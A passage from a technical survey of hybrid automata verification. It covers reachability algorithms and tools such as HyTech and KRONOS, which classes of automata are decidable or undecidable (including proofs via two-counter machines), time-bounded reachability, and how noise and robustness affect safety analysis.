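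If process 2's clock runs 1.1 times as fast, the condition for failure becomes $11a \geq 10b$, because a wait of $b$ on that clock takes only $b/1.1$ in real time, while process 1 can still take the full $a$ to write. With a wait of 10, a maximum writing time of 9.5 would be safe with equal clocks but isn't safe here. Since the analysis overapproximates, it proves safety when the condition does not hold, but does not by itself prove that the protocol fails when the condition holds.

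Henzinger and colleagues use the same technique on a railway crossing like the one described earlier, except that the unknown is the position of the sensor that detects the train. The train passes the sensor at up to 50 metres per unit of time, and the gate closes after 5 units on a clock that may be wrong by 10%. As before, the gate has to be closed when the train is within 10 metres. Using their program HyTech, they find that the design is correct if and only if the sensor is more than $287\tfrac{7}{9}$ metres away. A hand calculation gives the same distance. If the clock runs 10% slow, the 5 units take $5/0.9 = 50/9$ units of real time, in which the fastest train covers $277\tfrac{7}{9}$ metres, and adding the 10 metres gives $287\tfrac{7}{9}$.

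### HyTech, KRONOS and their successors

HyTech implemented the iteration for linear hybrid automata in general. Its first versions ran inside the algebra program Mathematica and manipulated the inequalities as symbolic formulas. Later versions are more efficient and use a polyhedra library written by Halbwachs and others in Grenoble. When HyTech finds a violation, it prints a timed run that leads to it, so that an engineer can see what went wrong. Henzinger and colleagues list case studies including a Philips audio protocol, an aircraft's landing gear, a steam boiler and a car's chassis controller.

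The Grenoble group built KRONOS mainly for timed automata, and Henzinger and colleagues recommend such specialised programs when all the variables are clocks. But Alur and colleagues ran KRONOS on a model of a reactor whose temperature changes at constant rates. Two control rods take turns to cool the reactor, and each must rest for a required time before its next use. If both rods are still resting when the temperature reaches its maximum, the reactor has to shut down. In one setting the reactor takes 2 units of time to heat up, the first rod takes 3 to cool it and the second takes 4. The second rod therefore rests for $2 + 3 + 2 = 7$ units between uses. KRONOS worked backwards from the shutdown and found that the reactor could reach it with a required rest of 8 units but not with 6. Each answer took about 0.03 seconds.

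These models were tiny. Frehse and colleagues credit later techniques with speed-ups of several orders of magnitude since HyTech. Much of the gain comes from faster ways to check whether a new polyhedron lies inside one that the program has already explored. The program repeats this check many times, and each full test can require a great many multiplications of exact numbers. It is quicker to compare boxes drawn around the two polyhedra first. If the new polyhedron's box doesn't fit inside the old one's, the new polyhedron doesn't fit inside the old one either, and the program can skip the full test.

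Fischer's protocol is still one of the problems in a friendly competition where developers compare their programs every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a version in which each process has its own clock, running at 0.5 to 1.5 times the true speed. With six processes, the product automaton has 28,672 locations. BACH, a program from Nanjing, checked the correct version in about 26 seconds and found the error in a faulty version in about 5 seconds.

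BACH checks safety without computing the set of reachable states. It lists the paths through the automaton's graph that lead to a bad location and solves one set of linear inequalities for each path. This takes little memory, but the number of paths is finite only if their length is limited, and the limit for these results was 30 jumps. The 26-second check therefore does not rule out violations that take more than 30 jumps.

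## Which reachability questions can be decided

The procedures described so far can run forever, raise false alarms, or check only a limited number of jumps ahead. For some kinds of hybrid automaton, a program can settle every safety question without these drawbacks, but provably no such program can exist for others.

A problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer. It is semidecidable if some program stops with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Both terms apply to a class of questions, such as whether a given linear hybrid automaton can reach a given bad set. For a single automaton and bad set, decidability is trivial, because the question has one fixed answer and a program that just prints that answer is correct.

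Reachability for linear hybrid automata is semidecidable because the round-by-round iteration eventually finds a bad state if one is reachable. If another program could confirm that every safe automaton is safe, running the two side by side would decide reachability. But reachability is undecidable, as shown below, so every correct program for proving safety fails on some safe automata.

### Why timed automata are decidable

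The clocks of a timed automaton can take infinitely many values. Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, sort these values into finitely many regions. Two valuations belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both valuations, or is above the largest constant that any guard compares it with in both.
- The same clocks stand exactly at a whole number.
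- The fractional parts of the clocks come in the same order.

(The second and third conditions ignore clocks that are above their largest constant. If a guard uses fractions, measuring time in a smaller unit turns them into whole numbers.)

For example, two clocks $x$ and $y$ with largest constants 2 and 1 have 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. The valuations $(0.3, 0.7)$ and $(0.1, 0.2)$ both lie in the region $0 < x < y < 1$, while $(0.7, 0.3)$ lies in another.

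All the states in a region can go on to visit the same sequences of locations and regions. They satisfy the same guards, because a guard compares a clock with a whole number. As time passes, they go through the same regions in the same order, because all clocks advance at the same rate and the one with the largest fractional part is the next to reach a whole number. From anywhere in $0 < x < y < 1$, for instance, $y$ reaches 1 before $x$ does. Resetting a clock also takes all the states in a region to a single region. The regions therefore form a bisimulation, like the blocks of the water tank, and a program can search a finite graph whose nodes are pairs of a location and a region.

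The graph can be enormous. If $n$ is the number of clocks and $c_x$ is the largest constant for clock $x$, the number of regions is at most

$$n! \cdot 2^n \cdot \prod_x (2c_x + 2).$$

This gives 192 for the two clocks above, well over the true number, and about $10^{23}$ for ten clocks with constants up to 10. A program can avoid storing the graph by following one path at a time and keeping only the current node. Alur and Dill use this to show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton's description and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in this way. The known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

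Reachability for timed automata with one clock is no harder than finding a path in an ordinary graph, but *Reachability in Two-Clock Timed Automata is PSPACE-complete* (2013) shows that with two clocks it is already as hard as with any larger number.

### Clocks that run at other speeds

Alur and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable for simple multirate timed systems. In such a system, every continuous variable is a clock with its own constant rate, a transition can only reset it to 0, and every guard and location invariant compares a single variable with a constant. The proof rescales each variable to an ordinary clock. For example, if a clock runs at rate 3 in every location and a guard requires it to be at least 6, an ordinary clock can replace it, with a guard that requires at least 2.

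The finite partition into regions depends on the restriction to single variables. Suppose a guard requires a clock $x$ of rate 1 to equal a clock $z'$ of rate 2. Rescaling replaces $z'$ with $2w$, where $w$ is an ordinary clock, so the guard becomes $x = 2w$. The valuations $x = 0.6, w = 0.3$ and $x = 0.6, w = 0.4$ lie in the same region, but only the first satisfies the guard. A region therefore no longer determines whether the guard holds, and no other finite partition can replace the regions.

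Comparing clocks that run at the same rate does not make reachability undecidable, because their difference stays constant while time passes. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023) notes that timed automata with guards such as $x \geq y + c$ remain decidable and can be exponentially shorter than equivalent automata without such guards.

### Two speeds and a comparison: the proof of undecidability

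Alur and colleagues prove that reachability is undecidable for automata that have clocks running at two different rates and can compare them. They do this by showing that such an automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer.

A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters, $C$ and $D$, which can each hold any whole number from 0 up. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is not 0, or jump to another line depending on whether a counter is 0. Mitra, in *Reachability analysis*, gives a program of seven instructions that multiplies 2 by 3. It sets $C$ to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to $D$ and subtracts 1 from $C$ until $C$ is 0.

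Two-counter machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. One counter can hold several numbers as the exponents of different primes, while the other serves as scratch space. The halting problem for these machines, which asks whether a given program ever reaches its final line, is therefore as hard as the halting problem for computer programs in general. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that the two-counter problem is undecidable.

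The proof translates each two-counter machine into an automaton that can reach a particular location exactly when the machine halts. If a program could decide reachability for these automata, it could also decide whether a given two-counter machine halts, which no program can do.

The automaton's location records the current line of the program. A clock $y$ resets whenever it reaches 1, which divides time into intervals of length 1, and the automaton generally carries out one instruction per interval. Each counter has its own clock $x$ of rate 1, and $x = 1/2^n$ at the start of an interval if the counter holds $n$. The automaton can therefore test whether the counter is 0 by checking whether $x = 1$ at that moment. It also has a spare clock $z$ of rate 1 and a fast clock $z'$ of rate 2.

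To keep a counter unchanged, the automaton resets $x$ when it reaches 1. This happens $1 - 1/2^n$ into the interval, with $1/2^n$ left, so $x$ equals $1/2^n$ again when the interval ends.

**Incrementing.** The clock has to end at half its former value.

1. When $x$ reaches 1, the automaton resets $z$ instead of $x$. At the end of the interval, $z$ will show $1/2^n$.
2. At some later moment in the interval, the automaton resets $x$ and $z'$ together. The model leaves this moment open, so there is a run for every possible choice.
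3. At the end of the interval, a guard requires $z = z'$. If $x$ shows $s$ at that point, $z'$ shows $2s$, so the guard holds only if $2s = 1/2^n$. Then $x$ shows $1/2^{n+1}$, as it should for $n + 1$.

For example, if the counter is 3, $x$ starts at 0.125. It reaches 1 after 0.875 time units, and $z$ then starts from 0. If the automaton resets $x$ and $z'$ at time 0.9375, the interval ends with $z = z' = 0.125$ and $x = 0.0625$, which is $1/2^4$. If it resets them at time 0.9, the interval ends with $z' = 0.2$, so the guard fails and the run can't continue.

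**Decrementing.** The clock has to end at twice its former value, which takes some preparation in the interval before.

1. In the preparatory interval, the automaton resets $z$ at an arbitrary moment. Later it resets $x$ when $x$ reaches 1, as usual, and resets $z'$ at the same instant.
2. At the end of that interval, $x$ shows $1/2^n$ and $z'$ shows $2/2^n$. A guard requires $z = z'$, so only runs in which $z$ also shows $2/2^n = 1/2^{n-1}$ continue.
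3. In the next interval, the automaton resets $x$ when $z$ reaches 1. At the end, $x$ shows $1/2^{n-1}$.

Most runs of the automaton get stuck because they reset a clock at the wrong moment. These runs don't affect the result, because a location is reachable if at least one run arrives there. If the machine halts, the run that resets every clock at the right moment reaches the location. If the machine doesn't halt, no run reaches the location, because every run that passes all the guards simulates the machine correctly.

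The automaton can be simple. Krishna and Trivedi give a version of the proof with five variables: four clocks of rate 1 and one of rate 2. The variables also stay small. The proof uses the infinitely many values between 0 and 1, so it relies on clocks that are exact however large $n$ becomes.

### Rectangular automata

Real clocks drift and real flows vary, so a modeller often knows a rate only to within a range. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a water tank with a valve. The water level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second in one valve position and rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second in the other. Each rate can vary within its range over time.

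In a rectangular automaton, every rate, guard, location invariant and reset gives each variable an interval with constant endpoints and never relates one variable to another. With two variables, such conditions describe rectangles, hence the name. Rectangular automata are more general than simple multirate systems because they allow each variable a range of rates and let that range change from one location to another.

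A rectangular automaton is initialised if every transition that changes a variable's range of rates also resets the variable to some value in a fixed interval, whatever its value was before. A clock that may run up to 10% fast or slow meets this condition because its range of rates never changes.

The water tank does not meet this definition, because turning the valve changes how fast the level rises or falls but does not reset the level. Most physical quantities, including temperatures and distances, behave the same way. If the valve turns only at one exact level, say 10 centimetres, the transition can "reset" the level to 10, which changes nothing and satisfies the definition. If the valve may turn anywhere between 9 and 10 centimetres, the modeller can let the transition reset the level to any value in that range. The model then has every run of the real tank and some extra ones, so a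 safety proof for the model also holds for the tank.

### From ranges to clocks

Henzinger and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable for initialised rectangular automata. They translate such an automaton with $n$ variables into a timed automaton with $2n + 1$ clocks, in three steps.

The first step replaces each variable with two that track the lowest and highest values it could have. Suppose the level in the tank starts at 10 centimetres and falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second. The lower variable $l$ falls at 4 and the upper variable $u$ at 2. After two seconds $l = 2$ and $u = 6$, and the true level can be anything in between.

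Suppose the automaton takes a transition whose guard requires the level to be at least 3. It can do so because some levels between 2 and 6 satisfy the guard. Taking the transition rules out levels below 3, so the new automaton raises $l$ to 3 and leaves $u$ at 6. If the transition gives the level a new value between 7 and 8, the new automaton sets $l$ to 7 and $u$ to 8.

This bookkeeping is exact. Each variable moves independently of the others, so every combination of values within the intervals is reachable. One can construct a run to any of them by working backwards from the end.

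Each new variable has a single rate in each location, and the second step rescales these variables so that every rate becomes 1 or 0. A variable may need different scales in different locations, but no old value needs converting, because initialisation requires a variable to get a new value whenever its rate changes.

The third step removes the variables with rate 0. The transition that stops a variable sets it to one of finitely many constants, and the variable keeps that value until it gets a new one. The automaton can record this constant in its location, so the only variables left are clocks.

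That accounts for $2n$ clocks. The extra clock handles conditions with strict or infinite bounds. For example, if a variable rises at a rate of at least 1 with no upper limit on the rate, its highest possible value becomes infinite as soon as any time passes, and the extra clock shows that time has passed.

Reachability is again PSPACE-complete, so by this measure it is no harder with drifting clocks than with perfect ones. The translation also implies that HyTech's iteration always terminates on an initialised rectangular automaton whose location invariants bound every variable.

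Those bounds are needed even for timed automata. Suppose a clock $c$ runs freely while a clock $d$ resets each time it reaches 1. After $i$ resets, $c = d + i$, so every round adds a new line segment and the plain iteration never ends. It ends if the program first merges all values above the largest constant. Henzinger and colleagues show how to do this for every initialised rectangular automaton with a short preprocessing step.

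### What breaks decidability

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that reachability becomes undecidable if this class is extended in any of several natural ways. Each extension lets an automaton multiply a stored value by a fixed factor such as 2 or 1/2 any number of times, which allows it to simulate a counter.

**Comparing variables with different flows.** The proof with two clock rates uses the guard $z = z'$, which holds only if one clock has run for half as long as the other. Henzinger and colleagues show that a single variable with any constant rate other than 1 makes reachability undecidable if guards can compare it with ordinary clocks. Copying a value from one variable to another has the same effect, since the copy can then continue at a different rate.

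Reachability becomes undecidable if even one variable is exempt from initialisation, meaning that it keeps its value when its rate changes. This holds whatever the variable's two rates are. The most important case is a stopwatch, whose rate is 1 when running and 0 when stopped. The proof does not need guards that compare two variables.

The construction works in rounds of 4 time units. A clock $c$ has the value $v$ at the start of a round and resets on reaching 4, so it is back at $v$ when the round ends. The automaton doubles $v$ in three rounds:

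1. In round one, the stopwatch $z$ resets to 0 at the same moment as $c$ and then runs. Both end at $v$.
2. In round two, the stopwatch stands still until $c$ reaches 4. It then runs for the $v$ time units left in the round and ends at $2v$.
3. In round three, the stopwatch keeps running, and the automaton resets $c$ when $z$ reaches 4. This leaves $2v$ time units in the round, so $c$ ends at $2v$.

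In round two the stopwatch holds the value $v$ while its rate is 0 and then continues from $v$, which initialisation forbids. To halve a value, the automaton sets another clock to an arbitrary value, doubles that value, and checks that the result equals $c$ by requiring both clocks to reach 4 at the same time.

Before this proof, researchers knew that reachability is undecidable with three stopwatches and decidable with one under strong extra conditions. The general case of one stopwatch was open.

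The result matters in practice because stopwatches measure accumulated time. Analysing the gas burner in the previous section requires one for the total leakage, and checking a legal limit on a lorry driver's hours requires one that stops during breaks. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, which studies the European regulation on drivers' hours, uses stopwatches that advance in discrete steps and have fixed whole-number bounds, so the number of states is finite. The gas burner analysis succeeded with continuous time, because a program can still solve particular cases when the class as a whole is undecidable.

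Reachability also becomes undecidable if the rates of variables may depend on one another, even if the same condition on the rates holds in every location. Take three variables with $1 \leq \dot{z}_1 \leq \dot{z} \leq \dot{z}_2 \leq 2$. If $z_2$ starts a round of 4 time units at 0 and a guard requires it to be 4 at the end, then $z_2$ must run at rate 1 throughout, and so must $z$. Requiring $z_1$ to go from 0 to 8 in a round likewise forces $z$ to run at rate 2. The automaton can therefore switch $z$ between two rates without resetting it.

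### Questions with a deadline

A machine often has to be safe only for a limited period, such as a flight or a shift. The question is then whether the automaton can reach a bad location within $T$ units of time. The undecidability proofs above do not apply to this question, because their automata spend at least one unit of time on each instruction and so can simulate at most $T$ instructions before the deadline.

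Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues prove in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) that reachability within a fixed time bound is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, whether or not they are initialised. This class includes every automaton whose variables are all clocks or stopwatches.

An automaton can jump any number of times before the deadline $T$. However, the proof shows that if some run reaches the location in time, then so does a run with at most $N$ jumps, where $N$ can be calculated from the automaton and $T$.

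Brihaye and colleagues first record the integer part of each variable in the location. Every variable then stays between 0 and 1, and each guard either imposes no constraint or requires certain variables to equal 1, in which case the transition resets those variables to 0.

If the highest rate is $r$, a variable needs at least $1/r$ units of time to climb from 0 to 1, so it can do this at most $rT$ times before the deadline $T$. A run with $k$ variables therefore has at most $krT$ transitions that require a variable to equal 1.

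For the remaining transitions, the proof cuts the run into stretches of at most $1/(r+1)$ time units and reduces the number of transitions in each. If a stretch goes round the same cycle of locations twice, one can delete the second trip and add the time spent in each of its locations to the first trip. The total time in each location stays the same, so the total change in each variable does too.

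A variable's final value depends on when it was last reset, and a variable might exceed 1 if its first reset came later than before. The shortening therefore leaves the times of each variable's first and last resets unchanged. Between those resets, the variable starts from 0 and has too little time to reach 1.

After the shortening, a stretch has at most

$$2k + (2k+1) \cdot L \cdot (2^{E+1} + 1)$$

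jumps, where $L$ is the number of locations and $E$ the number of transitions. For two variables, two locations and two transitions this is 94. Only finitely many paths are that short, and a program can check each path by solving linear inequalities.

The result fails if rates can be negative as well as positive, because an automaton can then work faster and faster. Suppose $x$ has the value $v$ and $y$ is 0. First $x$ falls at rate 2 while $y$ rises at rate 1, so $y$ is $v/2$ when $x$ reaches 0. Then $y$ falls at rate 2 while $x$ rises at rate 1, so $x$ is $v/4$ when $y$ reaches 0. Dividing $x$ by 4 in this way takes $3v/4$ units of time, so it gets faster as $v$ gets smaller. If $v$ starts at 1, successive divisions take $3/4$, $3/16$, $3/64$ and so on, which add up to 1. An automaton can therefore simulate an unlimited computation of a two-counter machine within one unit of time.

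Reachability is also undecidable when variables can be compared with each other, even if all the rates are positive and constant. Brihaye and colleagues prove this using rates of 1, 2 and 3.

In a second paper, *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues show that the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete. The best general methods for NEXPTIME-complete problems take time at least exponential in the size of the input, and the class NEXPTIME includes all of PSPACE. They also show how to compute all the states that an automaton can reach by the deadline. In one of their examples, the automaton can reach one location with a variable equal to $1/2^n$ for every $n$, but only after $n - 1 + 1/2^n$ units of time. Without a deadline, the variable's possible values at that location are infinitely many isolated points. Within three units of time, the variable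 gets no lower than $1/8$ there.

### The classes compared

The table shows whether reachability is decidable for each class, with and without a deadline. Every class in it consists of linear hybrid automata, so reachability is at least semidecidable. Where reachability is decidable, it remains so with a deadline, because one extra clock can enforce the deadline.

| Class | Reachability | Reachability by a deadline |
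|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | decidable, PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Simple multirate systems | decidable | decidable |
| Initialised rectangular automata | decidable, PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Clocks and one stopwatch | undecidable | decidable |
| Rectangular automata, no negative rates | undecidable | decidable, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Rectangular automata, any rates | undecidable | undecidable |
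| Constant rates, with comparisons between variables of different rates | undecidable | undecidable |
| Linear hybrid automata | undecidable | undecidable |

For reachability without a deadline, the boundary between decidable and undecidable classes has not changed since Henzinger and colleagues drew it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists reachability as decidable for timed, multirate and initialised rectangular automata, and undecidable for timed automata with a single stopwatch. The paper covers these results because finding a plan that takes a machine to its goal is also a reachability problem.

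Since then, researchers have mostly worked on richer questions. One is whether some value of an unknown constant, such as the waiting time in Fischer's protocol, lets a timed automaton reach a location. *Reachability in two-parametric timed automata with one parameter is EXPSPACE-complete* (2020) settles the case of one unknown constant and two clocks that guards compare with it. This case is decidable but may need exponential memory. The case of two such clocks and any number of unknown constants was still open in 2020.

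Another extension lets one automaton call another as a subroutine. *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* (2014) proves that even reachability within a deadline is then undecidable for timed automata with five or more clocks.

A third question is whether a controller that makes only some of the choices can meet its requirement whatever its surroundings do with the rest. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) shows that this is decidable if every variable has a single constant rate in each location and gets a new value whenever that rate changes. The proof again translates the variables into clocks. It does not cover variables whose rates can vary within a range, such as drifting clocks, which the paper leaves to future work.

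## Whether undecidability depends on perfect precision

The undecidability proofs above store a whole number $n$ as the clock value $1/2^n$, which no real clock can do exactly. If errors of 0.001 are possible, a clock that stands for 9 may look like one that stands for 10, because $1/512$ and $1/1024$ differ by less than that. So perhaps undecidability holds only for the idealised model and not for real machines.

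Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe the idea that undecidability depends on perfect precision as a folklore conjecture. It rests on three premises: the undecidability proofs need exact values that hold unlimited information, noise in every physical machine destroys such information, and safety is decidable once the model includes noise.

Some undecidability proofs store infinitely many numbers in a bounded range. Fränzle, Chen and Kröger (2019), in *In Memory of Oded Maler*, point out that some of these numbers must then crowd together, so even the smallest noise will confuse some of them. Other proofs avoid the crowding by storing 1,000 as the value 1,000, but then a variable has to grow without limit. That is at best unusual in engineering, since a robot, for example, moves within a fixed space. Nobody disputes that machines have noise,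 but whether noise makes safety decidable is contentious and depends on what "noise" means.

### How noise shortens runs

In *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999), Martin Fränzle proved one version of the claim that undecidability depends on perfect precision. Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2012), in *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator*, restate the theorem for automata whose location invariants bound every variable. The noisy version of such an automaton has the same locations, guards and resets, but whenever the original can flow to a valuation, the noisy version can also flow to any valuation less than $\varepsilon$ away. The theorem gives a computable number $N$ such that the noisy version can reach, in at most $N$ jumps, every state that the original can reach in any number of jumps.

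The reason is that noise provides shortcuts. Suppose an automaton has three locations and one variable, which stays between 0 and 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If two flows in the same location end at values less than 0.5 apart in a run of the original automaton, the noisy version can end the first flow where the second one ends and skip everything in between. Once it has taken every such shortcut, the remaining flows in each location end at least 0.5 apart. At most 21 values between 0 and 10 can be that far apart, so the shortened run has at most 63 flows across the three locations.

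The original automaton is therefore safe if the noisy version cannot reach a bad state within $N$ jumps. For linear and polynomial automata, checking this is a finite calculation.

A hybrid automaton is robustly safe if its noisy version is also safe for some $\varepsilon > 0$. A program can try to prove the noisy version safe for $\varepsilon = 1, 1/2, 1/4$ and so on, while also searching for a run of the original automaton that reaches a bad state. If the automaton is unsafe, the search finds such a run, and if it is robustly safe, some $\varepsilon$ gives a proof. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) calls a system robust if it is either unsafe or robustly safe, so this procedure decides safety for robust systems with bounded variables.

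The program runs forever only on a fragile automaton, one that is safe but becomes unsafe under any noise, however small. Fränzle considers these cases pathological and of no practical interest. But no program can decide in general whether an automaton is robust or fragile, as Casagrande and colleagues note, so a user still waiting for an answer cannot tell whether one will come.

Reachability is easier to analyze for timed automata. According to Asarin and Bouajjani, Anuj Puri showed that it remains decidable under arbitrarily small noise. *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) models that noise in terms an engineer can measure, widening every guard by $\Delta$ and letting the clocks drift by $\varepsilon$.

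### The margins of the tank and the burner

Fragile automata are easy to write by accident. The water tank that Alur and colleagues proved safe is fragile because its level reaches exactly its two limits, 12 inches and 1 inch. If the pump takes 2.01 seconds to respond instead of 2, the level rises to 12.01 inches and then drops to 0.98 inches.

The proof is nevertheless correct. Fragility causes methods that rely on noise to fail, but exact methods can still succeed. However, a fragile proof does not show that a real tank with a real pump will stay within the limits.

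Changing the design fixes this. If the monitor signals at 9 and 6 inches instead of 10 and 5, and the water starts at 2 inches, the level stays between 2 and 11 inches. The pump can then take up to 2.5 seconds to respond without the level falling below 1 inch.

The gas burner has slack from the start. Its pauses last at least 30 seconds, but suppose they could be as short as $g$ seconds. The worst intervals begin and end with a leak, so $n$ leaks of 1 second take up $n + (n-1)g$ seconds, and the rule that the burner may leak for at most a twentieth of the time becomes

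$$20n \leq n + (n-1)g.$$

Up to three leaks are always acceptable, because 3 seconds is a twentieth of 60 seconds, the shortest interval that counts. Four leaks require pauses of $g \geq 76/3$, or $25\tfrac{1}{3}$ seconds, and five or more leaks require less. So the requirement still holds if the pauses shrink from 30 seconds to $25\tfrac{1}{3}$. It fails with pauses of 25 seconds, because four leaks then fit into 79 seconds, and 4 seconds is more than a twentieth of 79, which is 3.95.

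The margin for the length of a leak is much smaller. If the pauses stay at 30 seconds and a leak can last $L$ seconds, three leaks take up $3L + 60$ seconds, so the requirement is $60L \leq 3L + 60$. Leaks can therefore last at most about 1.05 seconds. A leak detector that is a tenth of a second slow would break the requirement, even though the pauses could be 4 seconds too short without breaking it.

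Small errors can also add up over a long run, but they do no harm in the burner. There, $20z - y$ must not be positive after the first minute, and it falls by at least 11 in every cycle of leak and pause. Errors that are small compared with 11 in each cycle cannot reverse this fall.

### Noise that leaves reachability undecidable

Fränzle's noise has one fixed size for all runs. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, show that undecidability persists under a weaker kind of imprecision.

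Under their definition, two runs are close if they make the same jumps in the same order at nearly the same times. If one run jumps at times 1, 2 and 3 and another makes the same jumps at times 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3, the distance between them is 0.3. A location is robustly reachable if a tube of runs leads to it, meaning some run and all the runs within some positive distance of it. A location that the system can enter only when a clock shows exactly 1 is not robustly reachable, because almost every nearby run would jump slightly too early or too late.

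Henzinger and Raskin prove that robust reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata, even though robustness rules out the exact equality tests on which the earlier proofs rely. They simulate each computation of a two-counter machine with a tube of runs instead of a single run. Ordinary reachability also remains undecidable if every guard, rate and reset is an open interval such as $(1, 2)$, which excludes its endpoints.

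Their result is compatible with Fränzle's because the width of a tube may depend on the run. Each computation that halts needs a tube of some positive width, but a longer computation may have a much thinner one, and there is no smallest width. So the automaton needs only finite precision for any one computation, but there is no limit to how much it may need. No real machine has unlimited precision, so the result does not show that real machines are hard to verify, only that replacing exact conditions with intervals is not enough to make verification decidable.

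Asarin and Bouajjani study what happens as the noise shrinks towards zero. They count a state as reachable in the limit if the system can reach it under noise of every size, however small. Without noise, reachability for linear hybrid automata is semidecidable, meaning a program can confirm that a state is reachable. In the limit, a program can instead confirm that a state is unreachable, but cannot always confirm that it is reachable. So noise alone does not make reachability decidable. But if a system is robust, in that the limit adds no new reachable states, a program can confirm both kinds of answer, and reachability is decidable.

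They explain the mechanism with a Turing machine, a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In their model, noise may change any symbol more than $n$ squares from the machine's current position. Only the $2n + 1$ nearest squares can then hold reliable information, so the noisy machine has finitely many relevant states and a program can check them all. A larger $n$ means less noise. A computation that halts uses only a finite stretch of tape, so sufficiently distant noise cannot affect it. In a hybrid automaton, the digits of a variable correspond to the tape, and noise of size $\varepsilon$ corrupts the digits beyond a certain place.

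Precision thus acts as a kind of memory, and this helps measure how hard robust systems are to analyse. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) shows that reachability is in PSPACE if noise of size $2^{-q(n)}$ does not change the answer, where $q$ is a polynomial and $n$ is the size of the input. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that the problem can also be PSPACE-hard, both for discrete-time systems and for systems that follow differential equations. Reachability for timed automata is also PSPACE-complete.

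Fränzle and his colleagues wrote in 2019 that the hope of finding noise-resistant automata with decidable reachability had remained "mostly elusive". The positive theorems apply to robust automata, and a modeller usually cannot check in advance whether an automaton is robust.

### Questions that allow for error

Another approach changes the question so that a fragile system can no longer block the answer. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, do this with a program called dReach. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta > 0$, a maximum number of jumps and a maximum time for each flow. The program then returns one of two answers:

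- **Safe:** the exact automaton cannot reach a bad state within those limits.
- **δ-unsafe:** the automaton can reach a bad state if its conditions are loosened by $\delta$.

Loosening replaces every condition of the form $t \geq 0$ with $t \geq -\delta$. In an exact model of a bouncing ball, for instance, the ball bounces when its height is 0. In the loosened model, it may bounce at any height within $\delta$ of 0, and its speed after the bounce may also be off by up to $\delta$. Every run of the exact automaton is a run of the loosened one, so the loosened automaton is safe only if the exact one is.

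An algorithm can always return one of these answers, even when the conditions and flows involve exponentials, trigonometric functions or the solutions of differential equations. If both answers are true, as they are for the original tank, it may return either. The tank is safe, but with $\delta = 0.1$ the bad condition $y > 12$ becomes $y > 11.9$, which the level of 12 inches satisfies. The same happens for every other $\delta$, so "δ-unsafe" is always a correct answer for it. Gao and colleagues regard that as a benefit, because an exact analysis would not have revealed that such a small change makes the tank unsafe.

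If the answer is "δ-unsafe", the user can try again with a smaller $\delta$, as *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) suggests. If the system is robustly safe, a small enough $\delta$ will give the answer "safe".

The tolerance applies to the formulas as written, so its physical meaning depends on how the modeller writes them. A $\delta$ of 0.1 turns $y - 12 > 0$ into $y > 11.9$, but turns the equivalent condition $10y - 120 > 0$ into $y > 11.99$.

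Stefan Ratschan proved in 2014 that safety is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems, meaning that some algorithm stops with the right answer on every robust instance but may run forever on the others. According to *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026), he used perturbations of formulas similar to those in dReach. dReach, by contrast, always answers, but sometimes only about a loosened model.

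### Strict claims and a complete proof system

Abou El Wafa and Platzer avoid an explicit tolerance. They work in differential dynamic logic, a language for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. They allow only strict inequalities, such as $x > 0$, in a claim to be proved and only non-strict ones, such as $x \geq 0$, in an assumption.

A strict inequality that holds in some state also holds in all states close enough to it, so it has a margin, whose size need not be specified. Requiring strict inequalities restricts models little in practice. A controller cannot test whether $x$ equals $v$ exactly, but it can test whether $x$ lies strictly between $v - 0.1$ and $v + 0.1$, which is all that a real sensor could do.

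Their main theorem is that the proof system is complete for reachability. Whenever a claim of this form, that a hybrid system can reach some state, is true, a program can find a proof of it. Earlier completeness theorems for general hybrid systems assumed an oracle that answers undecidable questions. The margin makes the oracle unnecessary in three places.

- **Choosing a number.** If a claim says that a suitable number exists, the margin guarantees that a fraction will do, and a program can write down fractions.
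- **Following a flow.** The program can replace a curve with many short straight steps. If the steps are short enough, the error stays within the margin.
- **Repeating a loop.** A fixed number of repetitions is enough for all the starting states together. Suppose each pass through a loop doubles $x$, and the claim is that $x$ can exceed 1. If $x$ starts anywhere from 0.01 to 1, seven passes are always enough. If it could start at any positive number up to 1, no fixed number of passes would be enough. Non-strict assumptions, combined with bounds on the variables, exclude this second case.

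What remains is a statement of real arithmetic, which a computer can decide.

The theorem concerns proofs that a system can reach a state, for example that a car can get to a charging station. Safety is the opposite claim, that no run reaches a bad state. If the bad states are the target, the theorem guarantees a proof whenever the system can robustly reach them, which helps expose unsafe designs. If the system is safe, no such proof exists, and the search for one may never end.

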